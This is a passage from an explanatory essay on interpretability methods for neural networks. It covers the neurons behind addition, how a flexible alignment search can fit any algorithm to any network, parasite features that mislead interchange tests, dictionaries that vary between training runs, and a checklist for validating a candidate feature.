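In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block, account for most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the network's answers were more often off by one, which makes an even answer odd or an odd answer even. The answers were still roughly the right size, which suggests that whether the sum is odd or even has an effect of its own.

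The study covers one network and only questions that require addition. It doesn't explain how the network converts sums to months. But it may explain why Mueller and colleagues found no convincing carry in the same network, since a system that adds on several circles at once may not need one.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Alignment search is normally limited to directions and subspaces, which are linear functions of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves a task passes the interchange test on every network that solves that task.

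The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. The activations in a layer then identify the input, like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated function can make the test succeed by containing the algorithm itself. It uses the serial numbers of the donor and the recipient to look up what the algorithm would output after the interchange, then translates the result into activations that produce that output.

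Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks is completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesized algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible function, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random connections, which can't do the task.

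The usual response is to allow only linear functions. In the same experiments, linear functions came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, so a high score from one is some evidence about what the network has learned. But some networks seem to represent information in nonlinear ways, and a search limited to linear functions would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the functions should be.

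Another reply is that the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about which functions to allow are best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. One algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested, which just copies the first input, stayed near 50% even with a flexible function, which they attribute to that function's limited capacity. But the perfect scores on random networks were for examples the function had not seen in training, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't enough. Testing on new kinds of prompt or repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network would be more demanding.

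### Features that work by an unintended route

Linear functions can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which one activation, n, determines whether a verb is singular or plural, and another, g, records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. Suppose g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", n is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise.

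We can now take a direction halfway between g and n as the candidate feature and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The two sentences differ by 2 in g and by 0 in n. The interchange splits this difference equally, raising both g and n by 1. So n rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, although it never does.

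The candidate feature has the same defect as total cholesterol. Increasing it changes the verb if the increase comes from n, but not if it comes from g. Setting g and n separately would reveal this. The interchange also leaves g at 0, a value it never has in a sentence about a man or a woman. So even when the copied value is normal, combining it with the rest of the recipient's activations can produce a pattern that never occurs naturally.

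The same paper reports that the problem also arises in real language models, where alignment search found such features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The linear functions involved were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an interchange works through a direction that is inactive for all normal inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses parts of the activation space that normally have no effect. This is a fair point if the goal is to control the output, because the intervention does change it. But someone who wants to know how the network normally chooses a verb would draw a false conclusion from the parasite feature, even if intervening on it reliably changed the output.

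### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Another reason for doubt is that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often produce substantially different dictionaries of features, as Miller and colleagues note. Other researchers have rebuilt the features in one dictionary from a smaller set, so the original features may not be basic units.

Joshi and colleagues argue that rebuilding activations well doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the only possible ones. More varied data can help narrow the possibilities. For instance, a method that learns from pairs of texts can separate sentiment from topic if some pairs differ in only one of the two.

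Two different dictionaries could both be useful, just as the positions of two particles and certain combinations of those positions support the same predictions. But this defense works only if each dictionary correctly predicts the effects of interventions, which has to be tested separately. Miller and colleagues suggest that making directions nearly perpendicular may also help, because the mathematical guarantees for recovering a unique dictionary are strongest then.

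### A checklist for a candidate feature

1. Before testing, write down what the feature is supposed to represent, which outputs it should change, and which interventions count as setting it.
2. Set the same value using different donors and at least one method that needs no donor. Repeat the test with new wording and formats.
3. Try several values, including ones from inputs that the network gets wrong, and check that the output changes as predicted.
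4. Include cases in which the output should stay the same, and measure the effect on other features.
5. If the feature combines several directions or neurons, change them separately as well as together.
6. Check whether the activations after each intervention resemble those that actual inputs produce.
7. Compare the score with the results of doing nothing, copying all the activations, using a random subspace of the same size, and repeating the procedure on an untrained network.
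8. Train the method again from a different starting point and see whether a feature with the same effects appears.
9. Report the uncertainty in the score, allowing for repeated checks and for the number of features and layers tried.
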